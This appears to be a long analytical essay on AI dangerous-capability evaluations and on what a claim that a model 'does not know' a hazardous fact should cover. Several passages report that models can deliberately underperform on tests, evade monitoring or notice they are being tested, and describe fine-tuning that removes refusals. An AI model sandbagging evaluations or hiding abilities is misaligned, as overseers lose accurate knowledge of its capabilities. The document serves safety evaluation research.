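SecureBio leaves refusals out. This estimates the model's ability well if the refused questions are about as hard as the others, which may not be true if the model refuses the most specialised ones. For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI also counted refusals as right, cautiously assuming that the model could have answered every question it refused. This raised the score from 78.3%, just below OpenAI's 80% guideline for High capability, to 85.0%. The higher figure is useful as a ceiling, but it isn't evidence of what the model knows, because a model that refused every question would score 100%.

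Evaluators can avoid much of this guesswork by testing a version that doesn't refuse. SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying model but different safeguards. All four variants in its virology comparison scored between about 59% and 62% on the questions they answered, compared with 21.6% for human experts.

Their refusal rates varied far more. On one test of whether the model would help with a hazardous task, an early variant with OpenAI's biology filters switched off refused 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. A developer can therefore change which requests a model refuses without a comparable change in its knowledge.

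Anthropic also releases one model with two levels of protection. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable blocks most biology research tasks and passes those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz suggests that Opus 5 is weaker on biological threats partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. If he is right, Fable's protection comes partly from knowledge missing from Opus 5's weights. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 puts the model in CB-1, so avoiding that training didn't give Anthropic grounds to say it lacks knowledge of known hazards.

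### Training a model to do its worst

Refusals and filters offer little protection once a developer publishes a model's weights. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a family of open models, in August 2025, it tested how dangerous a model could become after such a release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the check.

OpenAI tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a process it calls malicious fine-tuning. It first trained the model to stop refusing requests, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to improve it on tasks in each field. During this second stage, the model could browse the web for the biology tasks and worked as an agent on harmless hacking puzzles for cybersecurity.

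Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, a private OpenAI model that OpenAI had rated below High in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other companies' open models, but it didn't substantially advance what was already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

Testing a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with web browsing is much more demanding than asking the released model questions, because it includes what an attacker could teach the model and what the model could find online. It therefore can't show what the original weights contained. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the training data, but a correct answer could come from material the filter missed, from fine-tuning or from browsing. A relearning test needs a comparison model that was never trained on the hazardous material to separate these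 sources, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights mainly needs to know what the model can do with all of them combined.

The conclusion has two limits. The comparison with other open models concerns only how much this release added to the existing risk, so it would allow each developer to release a model as dangerous as the previous developer's most dangerous one. The study also covers only the training methods and tools OpenAI had in 2025, but people who downloaded the weights can combine them with better tools for years afterwards, and OpenAI can't recall the weights.

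Further training can also be part of making an ordinary product. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5, an earlier biology model, by training GPT-5.5 further, and it did better than GPT-5.5 on useful biology tasks. OpenAI's tests again placed it at High but below Critical. This is some evidence about what specialist training adds, although OpenAI was training the model to be useful, not to be as dangerous as possible.

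### Do beginners do better in a laboratory?

A trial with people measures the help that most thresholds describe. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants then attempted a series of biology tasks in a physical laboratory, and the main outcome was how many completed the core sequence.

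In the trial, 5.2% of novices with language models completed the task, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, or about four people compared with five. These results give no sign that the models helped novices finish, but the trial couldn't have detected a modest effect on such a rare outcome.

The group with language models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, including 68.8% against 55.3% on growing cells, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to a model multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from models reducing success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. Participants with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. A modest benefit seems more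 likely than none.

The trial shows very little about what the models knew. A participant could fail because the model lacked a fact, because the participant didn't ask for it, or because the participant lacked the manual skill to use it. The high scores on SecureBio's virology questions come from newer models, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that beginners can fail even with a model that knows a lot. The trial also can't distinguish answers the models recalled from answers they inferred.

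The study addresses the objection from *Deep Ignorance* that people could find the information themselves. The comparison group also had the internet, so any benefit from the models is help beyond what people could get by searching. But the models date from mid-2025 and the participants were novices, so the result can't rule out that a 2026 model would help novices more, or that it would help a trained biologist.

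### Inferring safety from failed tests

The inability argument described in the first section uses a model's failure on tests as evidence that it is safe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through a version of this argument for cyberattacks.

The argument is that a model able to help cause the harm would pass the harmless stand-in tasks, and this model can't pass them, so it can't help cause the harm. The logic is valid, but the conclusion depends on several premises that the test scores alone can't establish.

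| What the argument assumes | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The testers listed every important route to harm | An attacker uses a route they missed |
| Anyone who could cause the harm could do the stand-in tasks | The model needs to help with only one difficult step, and the person does the rest |
| The model failed because it lacked the ability | It refused, or deliberately underperformed |
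| The testers got the best out of the model | An attacker has better tools, prompts or training data |

Anthropic's documents show how developers have weakened the claims they make from such arguments. In 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the kind of help for which its policy required a stricter tier of safeguards, called ASL-3, so it released the model under that tier. The card for the model's successor, Claude Opus 4.1, had a section on the next tier up, titled "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations". According to an unofficial summary, hugobowne's *Section 2*, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

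Ruling out the higher threshold is harder because testers can't list hazards that nobody has invented. MCNAIR found that the newest automated test for CB-2 in Anthropic's cards was an RNA sequence design task, introduced in May 2026. A model's success on one such task would be informative, but its failure would leave many other kinds of expert work untested.

It is also becoming harder to assume that models do their best in tests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. This shows that Astra could hide an ability, but it doesn't show that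 Astra did so in its biology tests.

Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra deliberately underperformed on biology tests. Sequitur Research found large improvements over earlier models, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts judged the model weak at coming up with threats. Deliberate underperformance could explain the disagreement, but so could differences between the tests, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

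### What European rules ask of testers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories agree to reduce the risk that weak elicitation makes tests understate a model's abilities, and the risk that the model deceives its testers by underperforming.

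The code lists several ways to elicit a model's capabilities, including more computation while the model answers, better scaffolding and tools, fine-tuning, and improved prompts. Where misuse is a concern, testers must at least match the elicitation that attackers could realistically manage. They must also match the model's expected use, including its tools, so a closed-book test alone wouldn't be enough for a product with web search.

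Like the developers' thresholds, these rules concern what a model can do, not whether its weights contain a particular fact. Under the code, developers can test with question sets, tasks, red-teaming and uplift studies, and they don't have to determine whether a correct answer came from memory or inference. The amount of testing required depends on the attacker, so a developer that publishes its weights would have to include fine-tuning in its tests, much as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

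## Which of the three should a claim of unawareness cover?

Company thresholds and the European code are based on what people can do with a model, so they don't define what a developer should mean by saying that a model doesn't know a fact. It could mean that the fact isn't stored, isn't retrievable or isn't derivable. Some people would drop the claim and report only how much the model helps someone cause harm. The best choice depends mostly on who holds the weights and what tools come with the model.

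### The case for covering storage

Storage matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then retrain the model. Testing such a model with a little fine-tuning isn't enough. *Deep Ignorance* points out that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the computers, code and expertise to run more. The paper also cites several earlier works that treat resistance to many kinds of tampering as strong evidence that a model lacks a harmful ability.

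*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates removal, which aims to eliminate the influence of chosen data on the weights, from suppression, which targets what the model outputs. It warns that people who treat the two as interchangeable will misjudge how well unlearning can meet legal requirements. By the same reasoning, a developer who has only suppressed a fact shouldn't claim that the model lacks it.

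A model can lack a piece of knowledge and still be very close to having it, which is a problem for claims about storage. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small chess models on games in which neither king was ever in check. When the models met their first check, the legal reply they ranked highest was the move played in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games.

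In a related experiment, a model that had never trained to predict replies to check gave about half of its probability to illegal moves that ignored the check. It had learned most of what it needed to choose a good response without learning that a player must respond.

Marosi and Antal then trained such models on replies to check. The models reached the target skill with less than 1% of the text an untrained model needed, or 3–7.5% counting some warm-up steps. Learning a made-up rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much text as learning the real one, so much of the saving came from what the models already knew about chess.

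The training needed to restore a skill also shrank as the models improved. In chess and ordinary web text, it fell about tenfold for each unit of log-odds by which an unfiltered model at the same stage exceeded the target score. If the target is 50%, for instance, restoring the skill takes about a tenth as much training when the unfiltered model would score 88% as when it would score 73%. A model with 7 billion weights followed the same pattern when it regained its skill in the programming language Rust, after a filter had removed nearly all text about it.

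A developer could therefore truthfully claim that two successive models lack the same skill, even if anyone could restore it in the second with far less data and computing. These experiments mostly concern skills that follow rules, and knowing a lot of chemistry probably doesn't give a model the same advantage in learning an arbitrary detail such as a date. Even so, a claim about published weights should state how much data and computing it takes to teach the model what it lacks.

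### The case for covering retrieval

Users of a closed service have no access to the weights, so if none of them can get the model to state a fact, it makes no difference to them whether the weights contain it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, calls suppression the more pragmatic aim because developers can rarely guarantee that they have erased something fully and irreversibly.

*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) gives this aim an exact form. For every query x and every unwanted fact k,

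Pr(the reply reveals k | x) ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance, and the model's other abilities should stay about the same.

No developer can test every query, so tests can never fully show that a model meets this definition. The tolerance also applies to each query separately, so someone who asks often enough may still get the fact.

A developer should report both how often a model refuses and its knowledge score, but shouldn't add them into one number, because they measure different things in different units. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, argues that a refusal rate alone understates the risk, because a model may refuse most requests and give usable instructions in the few it answers. A knowledge score alone overstates the risk, because the model may know hazardous facts but refuse to share them.

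A claim about retrieval also fails if the weights leak. The 10,000-step fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. At that speed, the few hundred steps that usually undo a safeguard would take less than an hour.

### The case for covering derivation

A toxic gas does the same harm whether the model remembered how to make it or worked it out. Shumailov and colleagues accordingly define a model's knowledge as all the information available to it, whether in its weights, in its context or in sources it can retrieve. Under this definition, a model with a search engine "knows" every page it can find, so a claim of unawareness has to cover those pages too.

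An unlimited claim of this sort is very hard to support. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define what it would take. Let K be the facts a model holds, U the facts that unlearning removes, and R the rules for drawing conclusions. Write Ω(K∖U, R) for the remaining facts and everything that follows from them, in any number of steps. The model has "deeply" unlearned a fact k only if

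k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R)

Suppose a developer has removed from a model the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model retains the facts that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone can deduce the removed one. To prevent this, the developer also has to remove at least one of the other two.

The researchers invented 100 people and wrote 48 rules about family relationships, such as the one in this example. They tested four unlearning methods on four models, removing one fact at a time. The methods either left the model with enough knowledge to deduce the fact or erased more than 20% of the unrelated facts. Families are also an easy case, because 48 rules could not cover all of a subject like chemistry.

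A more careful choice of what to remove reduces the damage. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, searched two models for chains of facts about Harry Potter characters that supported each fact they wanted to remove. If a model knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both Ron and Ginny, it can infer that they are siblings. The researchers treated the facts as links in a network and gave a link more weight if the model was more confident of that fact. They then looked for the minimum cut, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain.

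The table shows results for one unlearning method on Gemma 4, an open Google model with 31 billion weights. The middle column shows how far the model lost the facts in the supporting chains. A score of 1 means every chain was broken.

| Facts removed | Loss of supporting chains | Answers about nearby facts that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 target facts only | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| The targets and every supporting fact found | 0.999 | 19.6% |
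| The targets and the minimum cut | 0.583 | 84.4% |

Removing all the support nearly ruined the model's knowledge of the surrounding subject, while the compromise left many chains usable. The compromise worked better on Qwen3.5-27B, where it scored 0.883 and left 89.1% of nearby answers unchanged. But the average score on that model fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, and a hazardous subject could easily contain more than 200 facts. The search also missed some chains, which a developer therefore couldn't cut.

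Removal can't help when the fact is on a public web page and the model has a search engine. A claim that a strong reasoner with good tools could never derive the fact may be impossible to support. The best response is to limit the claim to a stated amount of time, set of tools and success rate.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran a test that could support a limited claim. They made three open models forget 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, then gave them programming problems that called for the forgotten algorithm. The models could run Python code, and a second copy of the model commented on failed solutions. For each algorithm, each model made 128 attempts without hints, 128 with a general hint and 128 with the method explained step by step.

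Nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any model without hints. With step-by-step hints, two of the three models recovered all 20 at least once. Gemma 4 12B never found Strassen's algorithm, a fast way to multiply tables of numbers, without hints or with only a general hint, but it succeeded in 88.3% of attempts with step-by-step hints. Comments on failed solutions raised success rates but didn't help the models recover any further algorithms.

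These results could support the claim that a particular model doesn't rediscover Strassen's algorithm in 128 attempts with Python and no hints, but not that it can't use the algorithm or that a larger model wouldn't find it. They also don't measure derivation cleanly. Some successes may be recall, because unlearning doesn't guarantee removal, and some failures may be side effects of unlearning. Even without unlearning, stopping models from writing an algorithm's name lowered their success rates by 19–39%.

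### The case for replacing the claim with uplift

A developer who measures uplift can skip the question of where the model got its answer. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) lists uplift studies among the ways to measure how much capability a model adds. In its simplest form,

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

This is close to what a regulator or a worried citizen wants to know, and the largest developers' thresholds already rest on it.

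But a model can have full knowledge of a hazard and still provide little uplift. A chatbot that recites the bleach-and-ammonia warning word for word provides close to zero uplift, because the warning is already on the label. A developer who reported this as "the model doesn't know" would be making a false claim.

A model's uplift also depends on who uses it and which other models are available, so it can change even when the model doesn't. Suppose a new model raises a beginner's chance of completing some task from 5% to 25%, and a chemist's from 80% to 82%. The uplift is 20 points for the beginner and 2 for the chemist. If another developer then releases a free model that raises the beginner's chance to 24%, the new model's uplift for the beginner falls to 1 point.

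A single figure for uplift can also hide variation. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) found that the uplift from one model varied by type of weapon, and differed between creating a plan from scratch and improving an existing one. Uplift is also hard to measure precisely, since even the trial with 153 novices left it unclear whether models helped or hindered them.

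Uplift should probably weigh most in deciding whether to release a model. But it can't replace a claim of unawareness, because someone who plans to retrain the model, connect it to new tools or serve a different group of users needs to know what the model itself contains and can do.

### What the choice depends on

Two people can accept the same test results and still disagree about what a claim of unawareness should cover, usually because they have different situations in mind.

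If only the developer has the weights, a stored fact that nobody can retrieve is a risk mainly if they leak. Once other people have the weights, the fact is a risk immediately. This is the main reason to insist that a claim of unawareness cover storage.

If a model can use a search engine, a claim that it hasn't stored a fact is nearly useless when the fact is on the public web, because the model can look it up. The claim is more useful when the fact appears only in a few documents that searches don't reach.

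Whether a developer can hope to rule out derivation depends on how rare the premises are. If school chemistry is enough to infer the fact, removing the premises would make the model useless to students, so the developer should admit that the fact is derivable and rely on filtering users' questions and the model's answers. If the premises appear only in a few specialist papers, the developer can leave them out of the training data along with the fact, with little loss of usefulness.

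It also matters whether the hazard is one short fact or a long procedure. A model can reveal a short fact in a single reply, and whoever reads it can pass it on, so even a very low success rate may be too high. A procedure requires the model to get many steps right, so complete success is much less likely. But the user may already know most of the steps. A model that gets two steps of a ten-step procedure wrong can still help someone who was missing one of the other eight. A claim about a procedure should therefore list the steps and give a result for each one as well as for the whole.

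### Matching the claim to the setting

The table applies these considerations to four common settings.

| Setting | What the claim should cover | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Storage, the cost of teaching the model what it lacks, and derivation with tools that outsiders could attach | Refusal rates, since anyone can train refusals away |
| Closed chat service without search | Retrieval, and derivation with thinking on and with documents that users paste in | Storage, unless a leak is a serious possibility |
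| Agent with search | Derivation with the agent's own tools, within a stated time and number of attempts | Storage, for facts that the agent can find online |
| Restricted access for vetted users | Retrieval and derivation in the version that everyone else gets | Unawareness in the vetted version, which is supposed to have the knowledge |

For the two middle settings, one set of tests with thinking and any tools turned on can cover both retrieval and derivation. The developer can then claim that users don't get the fact from the product, without establishing how they might have got it.

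Open-weight models need the broadest claim of unawareness, and it must stay true after release because the developer can't recall the weights. The tests should therefore allow for better tools than those available at release, as far as anyone can guess what they will be.

A developer may want one model that has the knowledge for vetted users and lacks it for others. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that keeps knowledge of a chosen subject in a part called a sink, a design much like Roland and colleagues' modules. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, the model mentioned Hogwarts when the sink was on. With the sink off, it wrote fluently about a meeting of colleges and mentioned nothing from the books. As with the modules, switching the sink off supports the claim that the model can't retrieve the knowledge, but not the claim that the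 knowledge isn't stored.

### A form for the claim

A usable claim of unawareness could follow this pattern:

> When people with *access* use *prompts* with *tools and documents*, *model version* outputs *facts* in at most *success rate* of attempts, each limited to *budget*. The claim expires when *expiry condition* is met.

For open weights, the access includes fine-tuning, and the budget includes the data and compute available for it. A claim about storage should also report the results of the completion and relearning tests, preferably alongside the results for a model that never saw the material.

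As an example, take HomeHelp 2.1, an invented household chatbot whose developer filtered out every statement of the bleach-and-ammonia warning. (A real household chatbot ought to give this warning, of course. Here it stands in for a fact that the developer wants to withhold.)

| Part of the claim | Entry for HomeHelp 2.1 | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Mixing bleach with ammonia gives off toxic gas, in any wording that conveys this | The developer counts only replies that name the gas |
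| Model version | The weights and built-in instructions released on 1 March | The developer updates the model but keeps the claim |
| Access | Text chat, with the weights private | Readers assume that the claim covers a leaked or published copy |
| Prompts | 200 wordings, including reversed questions and the opening of the label, with 1,000 replies to each | One wording fails where another would work |
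| Tools and documents | None | Someone adds web search, which finds the warning in seconds |
| Budget | One reply of up to 200 words, with thinking off | The model has time to infer the warning |
| Success rate | None in 200,000 replies, though up to 1.5% of similar wordings could still work | Readers take "none" to mean "never" |
| Expiry condition | Any change to the weights, instructions, thinking or tools, and in any case 1 September | The claim outlives the conditions of the test |

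The 1.5% figure is the 3/n bound for 200 wordings chosen at random. Adding 200 more wordings would halve it, but collecting 1,000 more replies to each wording would not lower it.

The expiry condition needs to cover new versions even when the developer filters their data the same way, because a more capable version may be able to derive the warning.

Listing the facts publicly may be a problem when the hazards are real. Shumailov and colleagues note that a malicious user can learn from a model's refusal to explain a particular recipe that the recipe is worth pursuing. That user would learn much more from a public list of everything a developer has tried to hide. The developer could give the full list to an outside evaluator in confidence and publish only the general subject, the number of facts and the results.

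### How "the model does not know this" misleads

Suppose HomeHelp's developer shortens the entries in the table to "HomeHelp does not know that bleach and ammonia are dangerous together." A customer then turns on thinking, and the model works out the warning in 61 of 100 attempts. The developer's tests were sound and the results in the table are still correct, but the developer had tested the model only with thinking off. The shortened claim omitted that condition, so the customer expected that the model couldn't produce the warning at all.

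An accurate statement would take only one more sentence: "HomeHelp 2.1 did not state the warning in 200,000 replies with thinking off. With thinking on, it worked out the warning in 61% of attempts."

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a second developer uses unlearning instead of filtering, and tests the finished chatbot thoroughly with thinking, search and pasted documents. The chatbot never gives the warning, because the developer trained it to avoid the subject wherever it comes up. The developer announces that the model doesn't know the fact, and a year later relies on that announcement to publish the weights. Nobody ran a relearning test, because the product was a closed service at the time and didn't need one. Someone then fine-tunes the model on ordinary text for an hour, and it gives the warning again.
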